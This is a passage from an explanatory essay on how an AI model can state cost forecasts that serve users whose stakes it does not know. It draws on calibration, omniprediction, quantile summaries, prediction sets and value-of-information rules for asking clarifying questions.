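The error also costs more when the stakes are higher. Acting on the narrow report roughly doubles the expected loss for a user who loses 99 times as much per dollar of shortfall as per dollar of overshoot, because the report is furthest from the truth in the tails. Even the 4:1 borrower who relied on the report's probabilities would expect to lose about $9,800, half their true expected loss.

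### Forecasting for an unknown user

No assistant has the true distribution for every question, so theorists have looked for weaker properties that still protect every user. Most of their work concerns yes-or-no events, such as whether a job will exceed its budget. Calibration is the obvious candidate. According to *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025), perfect calibration gives anyone who acts on the stated probabilities "no surprises", because their average loss matches what they expected, and "no regrets", because no other way of turning those probabilities into actions would have done better.

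Perfect calibration is unattainable in practice, and Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, ask whether a forecaster who does not know the user needs it. In their set-up, an adversary chooses the outcomes of T events in advance. Before each event, the forecaster states a probability without knowing the user's payoffs, and the user takes the action that would be best if that probability were correct. The user's regret is their total extra loss compared with someone who heard the base rate (the overall frequency of the event) every time. Nobody knows the base rate until the end. Regret counts as low if it grows more slowly than T, so that the average per event shrinks towards zero.

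Each user's losses define a scoring rule, which scores a stated probability by the loss of the user who acts on it. This rule is proper, meaning that the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief, because that belief leads the user to the best action. Low regret for every user with bounded payoffs means low regret on every bounded proper scoring rule.

A forecaster can do well on one scoring rule and still serve some users badly. Suppose that 500 out of 1,000 jobs exceed their budgets, and a forecaster states either 0% or 100% each time and is right in 80% of cases, for both kinds of job. Its average Brier score is 0.20, which beats the 0.25 from stating 50% every time. A landlord who can pay $500 for a precaution that prevents a $5,000 loss should do so whenever the probability exceeds 10%. With a constant 50%, the landlord always pays, at a cost of $500 a job. With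 the better-scoring forecasts, the landlord pays on half the jobs, which averages $250 a job, and bears the $5,000 loss on the 10% of jobs where the forecaster wrongly stated 0%, which averages another $500, for a total of $750. In Kleinberg and colleagues' version, the user faces an equivalent choice, a bet at nine-to-one odds. They also prove that for any bounded proper scoring rule, some forecasts score as well as always stating the base rate on that rule but fail badly on another.

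Calibration does protect every user. For each stated probability p, the expected number of events is p times the number of times the forecaster stated it. The calibration error is the sum of the gaps between these expected numbers and the actual numbers. In the example, the 500 forecasts of 0% implied no overruns but 100 happened, and the 500 forecasts of 100% implied 500 but 400 happened, so the error is 100 + 100 = 200. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no user's regret exceeds four times this error if payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The bound holds because, among the events that received forecast p, a user who knew the observed frequency q would do at least as well as one who knew only the base rate, and acting on p instead of q lowers the payoff by at most 4 × |p − q| per event.

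But forecasts don't have to be calibrated to serve every user. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give an example in which the forecaster states 25% before events that never happen and 75% before events that always do. These forecasts are badly calibrated, but they are always closer to the outcome than the base rate of 50%, so no user does worse by following them than by following the base rate. U-calibration error measures this weaker property as the regret of the worst-off user, or equivalently the highest regret on any bounded proper scoring rule.

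A V-shaped rule belongs to a user with two options who switches at a single probability v, like the landlord who switches at 10%. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, although there are infinitely many bounded proper rules, each is a weighted sum of V-shaped rules, with weights that add up to at most 2, plus a linear part that does not affect regret. So if no user with a single switching point has a regret above 100, no user of any kind has a regret above 200. In the budget example, landlords who switch anywhere between 20% and 80% gain from the forecasts, and those outside that range lose.

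Kleinberg and colleagues use this reduction to build a forecaster based on Hedge, a standard learning method that chooses actions at random and gives exponentially more probability to those that have paid off so far. The forecaster draws its probability at random from around the frequency observed to date, so that a user with any switching point acts exactly as if they were running Hedge on their own payoffs. The expected U-calibration error then grows in proportion to √T, so the average regret halves each time the number of events quadruples. Even a forecaster who knows the user's payoffs cannot guarantee slower growth. Ordinary calibration error grows at least as fast as T^0.528 in the worst case for any forecaster. The forecasts must be random because an adversary who could predict them could prevent the event whenever the forecast was at least 50% and cause it otherwise.

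Some users can do better than √T regret. A user with squared loss, for example, can get regret that grows only with the logarithm of T by forecasting the average of past outcomes. Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* that the earlier algorithms miss this rate, and they give one that achieves roughly √T for every bounded proper loss and log T for the smooth ones. An algorithm can therefore serve unknown users while adding little regret for those with smooth losses.

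### More than two outcomes

A renovation's cost can fall in many bands, and results for yes-or-no events do not extend to such forecasts just by applying them to each band separately. Kleinberg and colleagues construct forecasts of three equally common outcomes, A, B and C, that are perfectly calibrated for each outcome separately. When the forecaster gives A a probability of two thirds, for example, A happens two thirds of the time. One user chooses between an option that yields 3, 6 or 5 under A, B and C respectively, and a second that yields 5, 3 or 0. In one round out of nine, the forecaster gives A two thirds and B one third, and B happens. Under that forecast, the first option has an expected payoff of 4 and the second 4.33, so the user chooses the second and receives 3 instead of 6. In every other round, the user chooses the first option, as the base rates would suggest. Over T rounds,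 the user's regret relative to always choosing the first option is T/3, which grows in proportion to T.

Forecasts that are right about each outcome on average can still be wrong about particular combinations of probabilities, so a developer who checks an assistant's cost bands one at a time could miss these errors. There is also no equivalent of the V-shaped rules to simplify the check. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that with four or more outcomes, no family of rules described smoothly by a fixed number of parameters can generate all the others. Low regret is still possible, since their algorithm for K outcomes keeps each user's expected regret to the order of K√T.

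Full calibration quickly becomes impractical as outcomes gain dimensions, because the data it needs grows exponentially with their number, according to Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, uses a less demanding standard called decision calibration. This requires only that users' expected losses be right on average for the actions the forecasts lead them to take. Checking this can still take a great deal of data if users always pick the best action, because a tiny change in the forecast can change their choice. Checking takes much less data if users optimise only roughly, so that they are nearly as likely to choose a slightly worse action as the best one, which is probably closer to how people behave.

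### Competing with rules that use the details

The base rate is a weak standard, because an assistant that knows a house's age and size should beat a single number for all houses. Omniprediction, an idea from 2022, sets a higher standard by comparing the predictor with a class of rules that use such details. In *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*, Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) call a predictor an omnipredictor if, for every loss function in a chosen set, acting on its probabilities gives an expected loss within ε of the best rule in the class for that loss. The best rule can differ from user to user, but the predictor has to come within ε of each one using the same set of probabilities.

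One way to prove this guarantee is to imagine a world in which events happen with exactly the predicted probabilities. In that world, acting on the predictions is the best policy for every user. Suppose that the average loss from acting on the predictions differs by at most ε between the real and imagined worlds, and that the same holds for the average loss from following any rival rule. These two differences can change the comparison by at most 2ε, so in the real world, acting on the predictions has an average loss at most 2ε higher than that of the best rival rule.

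Earlier methods for handling many losses needed far more data than training for a single loss. Okoroafor and colleagues report that one 2023 method needs on the order of 1/ε¹⁰ examples to reach error ε, compared with 1/ε² for one loss. At ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is ten billion examples compared with a hundred. Their algorithms nearly close the gap. When events arrive one at a time and losses change at a limited rate as the action changes, regret over T events grows roughly as √T, as it would for a single known loss.

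A landlord's loss jumps when the stated probability crosses the switching point, rather than changing at a limited rate. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) proves that, because of such jumps, no forecaster can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T for all bounded proper losses at once, even with only two rival rules. In the proof, the outcomes are coin flips, and the details given to the forecaster depend on the flips. Afterwards, there is always some switching point at which one of the two rules would have made no mistakes, while the forecaster could only guess, so the regret is at least T/12.

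This is a worst case, in which the user's loss function depends on how the events turned out. The √T rate returns if the rival rules can state only a limited set of probabilities, such as whole percentages, or if the users' loss functions come from a finite list. For a finite list, the bound grows with √log(number of rules × number of loss functions), so with 1,000 rules, going from one loss function to 1,000 raises it by only about 41%. Liu and colleagues also prove that T^(1/3) is the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, for a broad class of better-behaved proper losses. Okoroafor and colleagues have an algorithm that covers all bounded proper losses when the examples come at random from a fixed population, which is closer to what a developer with a file of past renovations would have.

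Guarantees again require much more data when there are many outcomes. *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026) describes an earlier general result for k outcomes that needs on the order of 1/ε^(4k+2) examples. *Omniprediction with the Minimum Number of Linear Scores* (2026) cites another result, which makes different assumptions about the losses and needs about 1/ε^(k+1). With ten cost bands and ε = 0.1, that means roughly 10⁴² and 10¹¹ examples. These methods are unlikely to give developers a guarantee that covers every possible user of a detailed cost distribution, though they might give one for a single well-chosen threshold.

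### What a user could gain by correcting the forecasts

Even when an assistant's probabilities have low regret against the base rate, users may do better by correcting them. A landlord who keeps records might notice that only 20% of jobs go over budget when the assistant states 40%, and start reading 40% as 20%. Hu and Wu measure the gain from such corrections by replacing each stated probability with how often the event happened when that probability was stated, then calculating how much a given user's average payoff improves. The calibration decision loss is the largest such improvement for any user whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

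In their example, the forecaster states 40% half the time, when the true frequency is 20%, and 60% the other half, when it is 80%. The average calibration error is 20 percentage points. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50% still loses nothing, because each forecast is on the correct side of 50%. But the landlord with the $1,500 credit line, who switches at 30%, wastes $500 on half of the jobs, because at a stated 40% the landlord pays $1,500 to avoid an expected loss of $1,000.

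Hu and Wu prove that the calibration decision loss is never more than twice the average calibration error and can be as small as the square of that error. They give an algorithm that reduces this loss at a rate of about 1/√T over T predictions, faster than any algorithm can guarantee for the calibration error. So a forecaster can, in principle, give probabilities that are worth taking at face value for every user, without knowing who the users are.

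Verifying that a forecaster has done so is harder. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. If the forecaster never repeats a probability exactly, each probability has a record of only one event, so the best correction in hindsight is always 0% or 100%. The measured decision loss is then at least 1/9, however many forecasts are in the sample, although the true loss is zero.

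They solve this by having users round the probabilities before acting, so that each rounded value builds up a record. Gopalan and colleagues instead limit which corrections count, for example to those that never reverse the order of two forecasts. They show that a long-established recalibration method then does nearly as well as the best such correction for every proper loss at once. The rounding result is a reason for an assistant to say "about 45%" rather than "46.1%", since no realistic record could confirm the extra precision.

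### One answer to one user

These guarantees apply to totals over many events, and most of them provide no assurance about a single renovation. For one event (T = 1), a regret bound of order √T is as large as the payoffs. The algorithms also receive each outcome before making the next forecast, while an assistant rarely finds out what a renovation cost. A U-calibrated forecaster can also ignore the question. Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm uses only past frequencies, so it would draw its odds for a cottage and a mansion from the same distribution.

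The totals also apply one loss function to all T events, whereas an assistant answers many people once each. Suppose half of all jobs are in old houses, where 70% go over budget, and half are in new ones, where 22% do. An assistant that states 46% every time is perfectly calibrated. The owner of an old house who could pay $3,000 for a credit line to prevent a $5,000 loss would decline, because 46% is below the switching point of 60%, and would be $500 worse off on average. The owner of a new house who could buy the same protection for $1,500 would accept and waste $400 on average. If the rival rules took account of a house's age, omniprediction would protect both owners, but only if the assistant knew the age.

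A simpler bound applies to a single decision with two options. If the stated probability is p and the true one is q, the landlord chooses wrongly only when the switching point lies between them, and the expected cost of the mistake is at most |p − q| times the loss that the precaution prevents. If the assistant states 46% and the truth is 55%, the error costs a landlord with $5,000 at stake at most $450 in expectation, and nothing if the switching point is 30%. Nobody can observe q for one renovation, so the landlord has to judge the likely gap from the assistant's record on similar jobs.

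## How much of the distribution must the answer contain?

A full distribution can serve every user, but a chat reply has room for only a few numbers. Some users need only one. The estimator can act on the mean, the borrower on the 80% quantile, and the landlord on the chance of passing $21,000. An assistant that gave all three numbers would serve all three people without knowing which of them had asked, but a fourth person with other stakes may need a different number.

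### Counting the numbers

Frongillo and Kash (2015), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, define the elicitation complexity of a summary as the smallest number of values a forecaster must report so that some score rewards reporting them honestly and a reader can calculate the summary from them. The measure adapts an idea from Nicolas Lambert and colleagues.

The variance, for example, has a complexity of two. No score is strictly consistent for the variance alone, but a forecaster can report the mean cost and the mean of the squared cost, and squared error rewards honest reports of both. With costs in thousands of dollars, these are 22.66 and 659.5 for the renovation. Subtracting 22.66² from 659.5 gives a variance of about 146, or a standard deviation of about $12,100.

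The definition needs a restriction, because a forecaster could otherwise cheat by packing several numbers into one, for example by alternating their digits. Frongillo and Kash therefore count only reports that satisfy a simple balancing equation. For the mean, the average of cost minus report must be zero. For the 80% quantile, the probability that the cost is at or below the report must be 0.8. Lambert and colleagues instead required that each reported value be scorable on its own.

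The choice matters for questions with a right answer. Suppose four rules might apply to moving a wall, and the user wants to know how likely the leading one is to be right. Lambert's version needs three values, enough to reconstruct all four probabilities. Frongillo and Kash allow a slightly broader class of reports, so their version needs only two values, the leading answer and its probability.

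An answer for a group of users must contain enough numbers to determine each user's best answer. Borrowers with different ratios of shortfall cost to overshoot cost need different quantiles, and Frongillo and Kash prove that k different quantiles require k numbers. A whole distribution requires n − 1 numbers if it covers n options, and infinitely many if it covers a continuous cost. These counts assume that the assistant's beliefs could take a wide range of shapes. If everyone knew that its beliefs about costs were always lognormal, the median and the 90% quantile would determine the rest of the distribution.

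A user may also want to know how well the best answer is likely to do. If finding the best answer takes k values, finding its expected loss usually takes one more. Under squared loss, for example, the best answer is the mean, and its expected loss is the variance.

Exact answers for everyone are impossible, so in *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions*, Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues (2024) ask how many numbers a forecaster must report to give every user in a large group a nearly optimal action. They imagine a retailer who sells an item for $1 and must decide how much to stock when the wholesale price changes daily. The best stock is the 60% quantile of demand at a wholesale price of 40 cents and the 30% quantile at 70 cents, so a forecaster who doesn't know the price can't tell which quantile to report.

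Suppose outcomes are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and users' losses change at a limited rate as the outcome changes. Then about 1/ε numbers are enough for every such user to get within ε of the best expected loss. The numbers can be the probabilities of equal-width bands. For renovations capped at $100,000 and ε = 0.01, that means 100 bands of $1,000. For the borrower and the estimator, each further dollar of error also adds at least as much loss as the last. Gopalan and colleagues show that about 1/ε^(2/3) numbers are enough in such cases, or about 22 here, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Neither result covers the landlord, whose loss jumps at the budget.

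Even 22 numbers are too many for most replies. But these counts are enough to protect users whatever the shape of the distribution, and a smooth distribution with one peak needs far fewer.

### Who can use which summary

The table lists some short summaries of the renovation belief.

| Summary | For the renovation | Users it serves exactly | Users it leaves guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | $22,700 | Those with squared loss, or with a fixed-price offer to compare | The borrower and the landlord |
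| Median | $20,000 | Those with absolute loss, or with a budget and two equally bad mistakes | The borrower |
| Mean and variance | $22,700, with a standard deviation of $12,100 | Those with squared loss who also want to know how large it will be | Anyone who needs a quantile but does not know the belief's shape |
| 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles | $10,500, $20,000 and $38,000 | Those for whom a shortfall costs one ninth as much as an overshoot, the same, or nine times as much | Anyone concerned with the far tails |
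| Threshold probability | 46% above $21,000 | Those with two options and a fixed loss past $21,000, at any ratio of cost to loss | Anyone with another threshold |
| 80% interval without a centre | $10,500 to $38,000 | Those whose ratio is one to nine or nine to one, if the tails are equal | Anyone who needs a typical cost |

The interval in the last row leaves out only the median of the three quantiles, but this matters when the distribution of costs is skewed. A reader who takes the interval's midpoint as the typical cost gets $24,250, which is higher than both the median and the mean. Under absolute loss, acting on the midpoint gives an expected loss about 8% higher than acting on the median.

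The mean and variance can mislead too. A reader who assumes a bell curve will conclude that the renovation has a 3% chance of having a negative cost. But the same assumption works well for the borrower, who would calculate an 80% quantile of $32,800. Acting on that figure raises the expected loss by only about 1%.

### The borrower with three quantiles

Suppose the assistant gives only the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. The borrower needs the 80% quantile, which is three quarters of the way from 50% to 90%. Interpolating in a straight line gives

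20,000 + 0.75 × (38,000 − 20,000) = 33,500

The true 80% quantile is $30,500. Straight-line interpolation overshoots because the true quantiles rise slowly at first and then faster. The borrower's expected loss is about $19,200 at $33,500, compared with $18,800 at the best answer, so working from three numbers instead of the whole distribution raises the expected loss by about 2%. Acting on the median alone would have raised it by 36%.

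The other two users also get close to the right answers. For the landlord, the same interpolation gives a 48% chance of exceeding $21,000, against a true chance of 46%. For the estimator, a common rule of thumb weights the three quantiles by 30%, 40% and 30%. This gives a mean of about $22,600, within about $100 of the true mean.

Adding the 25% and 75% quantiles reduces the borrower's extra loss to about 0.2%. For a belief like this one, then, most of the benefit comes from giving three numbers instead of one, and giving five adds little more.

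### Beliefs that three quantiles hide

The same three quantiles can come from a belief with two peaks. With these quantiles, the cost has a 40% chance of falling between $20,000 and $38,000, but they don't show how that 40% is spread within the range. If the builder may find rot behind a wall, and repairing it would add a large and fairly predictable sum, nearly all of the 40% might lie between $36,000 and $38,000.

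The borrower would still interpolate to $33,500, but that amount would have only about an even chance of being enough. The best loan would be $37,500, and the mistake would add about $4,900 to the expected loss, compared with about $400 under the lognormal belief. A landlord with a budget of $33,000 would infer a 21% chance of exceeding it when the true chance was about 50%. The $1,500 credit line is worth buying when that chance is above 30%, so the landlord would wrongly decline it. Reporting the 75% quantile would reveal the problem, because it would be about $37,250 instead of $28,000. A sentence about the rot would reveal it too, and the user would also learn what to inspect.

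Rare catastrophes are harder to see in quantiles. If the renovation has a 2% chance of a structural failure that brings the bill to $400,000, and the rest of the belief is unchanged, the three quantiles barely move, to $10,600, $20,300 and $40,200, while the mean rises by a third, to $30,200. A homeowner who estimates the mean from the quantiles gets about $23,400 and declines a fixed-price offer of $26,000 that would save $4,200 on average. The mean and variance would show the danger, because the standard deviation rises from $12,100 to about $54,000.

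Users whose decisions depend on the far tail need more than the three quantiles. A family that would have to sell the house if the bill passed $60,000 can tell from them only that the chance is below 10%. Under the lognormal belief it is 1.4%, but 0.1% or 9% would also be consistent with the same quantiles. A borrower who loses 99 times as much per dollar of shortfall as per dollar of overshoot needs the 99% quantile, $64,000. Borrowing only $38,000, the largest figure in the reply, would more than double the expected loss.

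### Users who want a guarantee

Risk-averse users who put a guarantee ahead of a good average may not need a probability for every outcome.

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) studies users who choose a probability, such as 80%, and want the highest level of utility that they will reach with at least that probability. In finance, this level is called the value at risk. The assistant gives such a user a prediction set, a list or range of outcomes that contains the true one with the chosen probability. The user then finds the worst result of each action over the outcomes in the set and takes the action whose worst result is best, which is called the max-min rule.

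Suppose the borrower wants an 80% guarantee and has the interval from $10,500 to $38,000. For a loan of x within that range, the largest losses occur at the two ends. The borrower loses 4 × (38,000 − x) if the bill is $38,000 and x − 10,500 if it is $10,500. A larger loan reduces the first loss and increases the second, and both are $22,000 when the loan is $32,500. By borrowing that amount, the borrower can be at least 80% sure of losing no more than $22,000, without knowing the median or anything else about the distribution inside the interval.

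Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, gives a short proof that this works for any user. The outcome is in the set with at least the stated probability, and when it is, the result is at least as good as the worst result in the set. The proof that sets can also give the best possible guarantee starts with the action that has that guarantee and collects all the outcomes for which it does at least that well. Those outcomes have the required probability by definition, so they form a valid set, and the max-min rule on that set gives an equally good guarantee.

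This second step depends on the user's stakes. A loan of x keeps the borrower's loss within L for any bill from x − L to x + L/4, a range 1.25 × L wide. The smallest L therefore comes from the shortest interval that holds 80% of the probability, which runs from about $7,600 to $32,000. Using this interval, the homeowner borrows $27,100 and has an 80% chance of losing no more than about $19,500. Another homeowner, who only wants the smallest loan with an 80% chance of covering the bill, needs a different set, which contains every cost up to $30,500. An assistant that does not know the stakes can offer a set that gives every user a valid guarantee, but it won't be the best guarantee for all of them.

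Sets have a practical advantage over distributions. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that adjust a model's sets using past cases with known outcomes. The adjusted sets can achieve the stated coverage even when the model's probabilities are wrong, provided that the new case is statistically like the old ones. This coverage holds on average over many cases, so the guarantee that Kiyani and colleagues build on conformal prediction does too.

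### What happens outside the set

The max-min rule ignores every outcome outside the set, however terrible. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, adapt it for users who care about expected loss. They ask how high the expected loss of an action could be under any distribution that gives the set its promised coverage. If the set misses with probability at most α, the answer is

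worst loss inside + α × (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

where the second term counts as zero if the worst loss is inside the set. The user chooses the action with the lowest total.

Suppose a homeowner wants to remove a wall, and a 95% prediction set contains only one answer, that the wall is not load-bearing. An engineer's survey costs $800. If the wall is load-bearing, removing it without a survey causes $60,000 of damage, while ordering the survey limits the total cost to $6,000, including the survey. If the wall is not load-bearing, skipping the survey saves $800, so the max-min rule, applied only to the answer in the set, favors skipping it. When the penalty for outcomes outside the set is included, skipping the survey has an expected cost of up to 0.05 × 60,000, or $3,000, and ordering it has an expected cost of up to 800 + 0.05 × 5,200, or $1,060, so the homeowner should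 order it.

In tests on medical diagnosis and other safety-critical decisions, Wang and Dobriban found that their method made fewer critical mistakes than the max-min rule, especially when errors outside the set caused large losses. Their theory assumes that the set has its stated coverage for each kind of case, which no method can ensure in general. It also assumes that the worst loss is finite. The cost of a renovation has no natural upper limit, so the user has to choose one, and that choice can determine the decision.

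Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, object that a prediction set does not show which of its members are more credible, so how best to use it is not well defined. They describe several strategies. Some people form their own judgement and check whether it is in the set. Others consider only the options in the set, and clinicians have used sets to rule critical conditions in or out. A borrower using the first strategy would keep a friend's guess of $18,000 because it lies within the assistant's range. Acting on that guess gives an expected loss 54% above the minimum, even though the range was correct.

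Hullman and colleagues also note that some applied work describes the coverage of such sets as if it applied to the individual case. An interval method can cover 80% of all renovations but a much smaller share of those in old houses. Calibrated probabilities have a similar weakness, but someone with no other information can at least use them to weigh one outcome against another.

### Summaries that no score can reward alone

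The shortest 80% interval gives the borrower the best guarantee. But *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) proves that no score can reliably reward a forecaster for reporting it unless the possible beliefs are quite restricted. One of the paper's examples can be restated with renovation costs. Under belief A, there is an 80% chance that the cost is between $10,000 and $20,000, spread evenly over that range, and a 20% chance that it is between $30,000 and $60,000. Belief B is the same except that its 80% is spread evenly between $10,000 and $30,000. The shortest 80% interval is therefore $10,000 to $20,000 under A and $10,000 to $30,000 under B.

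Now suppose a forecaster is 99% sure of A and gives B the other 1%. The interval from $10,000 to $20,000 holds only 79.6% of the probability, and the shortest interval that holds 80% stretches to $30,000. Under a strictly consistent score, the narrow interval would need a better expected score than the wide one by some definite margin when the forecaster is certain of A, and a worse one as soon as B has any probability. But expected scores change smoothly with the forecaster's probabilities, so a small enough probability of B cannot reverse that margin, and no score can meet both requirements.

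A request for "a range with an 80% chance of containing the cost" is no better. Many intervals satisfy it, and Brehmer and Gneiting show that no score singles out exactly those intervals. The equal-tailed interval, which leaves a 10% chance on each side, avoids the problem because its ends are two quantiles, and a sum of pinball losses rewards accurate reports of both. In the usual form of this score, the penalty for an 80% interval is its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it.

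Users also benefit from knowing which kind of interval they have. The intervals $10,500 to $38,000 and $7,600 to $32,000 each have an 80% chance of containing the renovation's cost, but the cost has a 10% chance of exceeding the top of the first and about a 17% chance of exceeding the top of the second.

A score also cannot reward a correct report of conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst cases, when a forecaster reports it alone, as jobs A and B showed earlier. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, prove that a score can do so if the forecaster also reports the quantile where the worst cases begin. The more expensive half has the same average for both jobs, but it begins at the median, which is $10,000 for job A and $8,000 for job B. The correct reports for the two jobs now differ, so the same report no longer has to be best for both,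 which removes the contradiction. The result disproved a conjecture by Frongillo and Kash, who then extended the result to many other measures of risk.

These limits apply to grading, so an assistant can still report such summaries. A developer can grade the model on its full distribution or on many quantiles, and the assistant can then calculate the shortest interval from those. Two numbers are enough for the average of the worst cases. The assistant can say that the most expensive fifth of outcomes averages about $41,500, provided it also says that this fifth begins at $30,500.

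## Should the assistant ask about the stakes or guess them?

Three quantiles serve many users well, but people who ask what a renovation will cost often want one figure. An assistant that gives one without knowing the user's stakes can assume average stakes, infer the user's stakes from context, ask about them, or give conditional advice, such as "if running short would be far worse for you than having money left over, plan for $30,000".

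### Answering for average stakes

Suppose every user has a pinball loss, with a weight of α per dollar of shortfall and 1 − α per dollar of overshoot. The assistant does not know α for this user but has a prior, which is a probability for each value α might take. Let S be the expected shortfall of an answer and O its expected overshoot. A user with weight α expects to lose α × S + (1 − α) × O. Since S and O are the same for everyone who acts on that answer, the average over the prior is

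ᾱ × S + (1 − ᾱ) × O

where ᾱ is the mean weight. This is again a pinball loss, so the best single answer is the ᾱ quantile, and nothing about the prior matters except its mean. A prior that is symmetric around one half has a mean of one half, which makes the median, $20,000, the best answer. If half of the users are like the borrower, with a weight of 0.8, and the rest weigh both errors equally, the mean is 0.65 and the best answer is about $24,200. Acting on it raises the borrowers' expected loss by 11% and everyone else's by 8%.

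Users at the extremes pay much more for an average answer. The table shows how much they lose by acting on the median.

| Cost of a dollar short to a dollar over | Best answer | Extra expected loss at $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | $10,500 | 131% |
| 1 to 4 | $13,100 | 42% |
| 1 to 1 | $20,000 | 0% |
| 4 to 1 | $30,500 | 36% |
| 9 to 1 | $38,000 | 103% |
| 99 to 1 | $64,000 | 940% |

The best single answer is $20,000 whether users are split evenly between the first and fifth rows or are all in the third. It at least doubles everyone's expected loss in the first case but doesn't increase anyone's in the second.

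The result also depends on making each user's two weights add up to one, which counts all users equally. Suppose instead that a dollar of overshoot costs every user $1, while a dollar of shortfall costs half of them $4 and the other half 25 cents. The ratios are still 4:1 and 1:4, but a dollar of shortfall now costs $2.125 on average, so the best answer is the 68% quantile, about $25,300. Users who fear a shortfall have more money at stake, so they pull the answer up. A developer who averages over users therefore has to decide whether to minimise total losses or weight all users equally, even those with small stakes.

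### Inferring the stakes from context

A message often contains clues about the user's stakes. Suppose the assistant thinks the user is equally likely to be the borrower or a saver with the opposite stakes, for whom a dollar set aside needlessly costs four times as much as a dollar of shortfall. The user then adds that the bank needs a figure by Friday, which raises the probability of a borrower to 90%. The mean weight rises to 0.74 and the best answer to $27,600. A borrower who acts on this answer has an expected loss only 2% above the minimum, but the one user in ten who is a saver has an expected loss of 2.7 times the minimum.

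Language models can judge roughly how serious an error would be. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) had models compare questions four at a time and pick those where a failure would have the most and the least serious consequences. On 1,500 questions, the ranking built from these choices had a rank correlation of 0.71 with a ranking from 25 human annotators, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

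Models do less well when they have to assess the risk of a single question and act on it. Lei and colleagues scored answers and refusals on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises errors according to their consequences. They told four models to evaluate the potential risk before answering. DeepSeek V4 Flash's score rose from 0.61 to 0.75 and MiMo V2.5's from 0.62 to 0.72, but Qwen3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna gained about 0.01 or less. A simple hint about refusing raised all four models' scores by 0.07 to 0.13.

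A severity rating would also have limited use for the renovation, because a wrong estimate may be equally serious for the borrower and the saver even though one needs a higher figure and the other a lower one.

### When a question is worth asking

Decision theorists value a question by how much the reply is expected to improve the decision. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this idea to AI assistants. In terms of losses, their rule is

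net value of asking = expected loss now − average expected loss after the reply − cost of asking

The assistant should ask the question with the highest net value if that value is above zero, and otherwise answer. OpenAI's 2025 guidance on clarifying questions is an informal version of the same comparison.

Suppose that a dollar of shortfall costs the borrower 8 cents and a dollar of overshoot costs 2 cents, and that these costs are reversed for the saver. The user is equally likely to be either one, and reading and answering a question takes $5 worth of their time and attention.

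- Without asking, the assistant says $20,000, and the expected loss is $434.
- If it asks and the user is the borrower, it says $30,500, with an expected loss of $377.
- If it asks and the user is the saver, it says $13,100, with an expected loss of $250.

The average after asking is $313, so asking saves $121, well above its $5 cost. With the clue about the bank, asking would save about $51, still more than it costs.

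Now suppose the same two people ask about a repair with a median cost of $500 and the same relative uncertainty. Every loss is one fortieth as large, so asking saves only $3, and the assistant should just say $500. The best figure depends on the ratio between the two costs, but the value of asking also depends on their size.

Even when the stakes are high, a question is not worth asking if the answer would not change the advice. Suppose the assistant does not know whether the landlord's credit line costs $500 or $1,500. The landlord's switching point is 10% at the lower price and 30% at the higher one. Both are below the 46% chance of exceeding the budget, so the advice is the same either way. An assistant that chose questions by how much it would learn might still ask about the price. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares a system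 that asks only when the expected benefit exceeds that of acting at once with a variant that maximises information gain.

The $121 saving also depends on people knowing their own stakes. When one user in five gives the wrong reply, the saving falls to about $42 if the assistant allows for such mistakes by moving its figure only part of the way, and to about $17 if it treats every reply as correct. Few people could say that a shortfall costs them four times as much as an overshoot. "Would you rather end up $5,000 short or have borrowed $5,000 too much?" is easier to answer, but the answer shows only which error is worse.

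Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the rule's inputs by listing what the user might want, giving each possibility a probability, and simulating replies to each question. In one test, the models either guessed an animal from a list of 100, for 1 point, or diagnosed a patient with one of 15 illnesses, for 10 points. Across four kinds of task and several penalties per question, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. These alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence passed a set level. In a flight-booking task, the models did not know the user's preferences, such as how much they minded stops, which is close to not knowing their loss function. But the researchers fixed the points and the penalty per question in advance, and an assistant talking to a stranger would have to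 estimate both.

### Conditional advice

The assistant can avoid the delay by answering for several kinds of stakes at once:

"I estimate about $20,000. If running short would be several times worse for you than having money left over, $30,500 would be a better figure to plan for. If having money left over would be several times worse, $13,000 would be better."

These figures are the 50%, 80% and (roughly) 20% quantiles, each with a note on who should use it. Any user whose cost ratio lies between 1:9 and 9:1 can get within about 13% of their lowest expected loss by choosing the best of the three. With the median alone, the extra loss can reach 131%. Users also don't have to reveal anything about their finances.

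The wording of the condition matters. If the assistant wrote "if running short is the costlier error, plan for $30,500", a user for whom running short was 1.2 times as costly as the opposite error would follow that advice, and their expected loss would be 30% higher than necessary. Planning for the median would have raised it by less than 1%. The advice also doesn't help the landlord, who needs another sentence about budgets. A reply that tried to cover everyone would soon be longer than most people would read.

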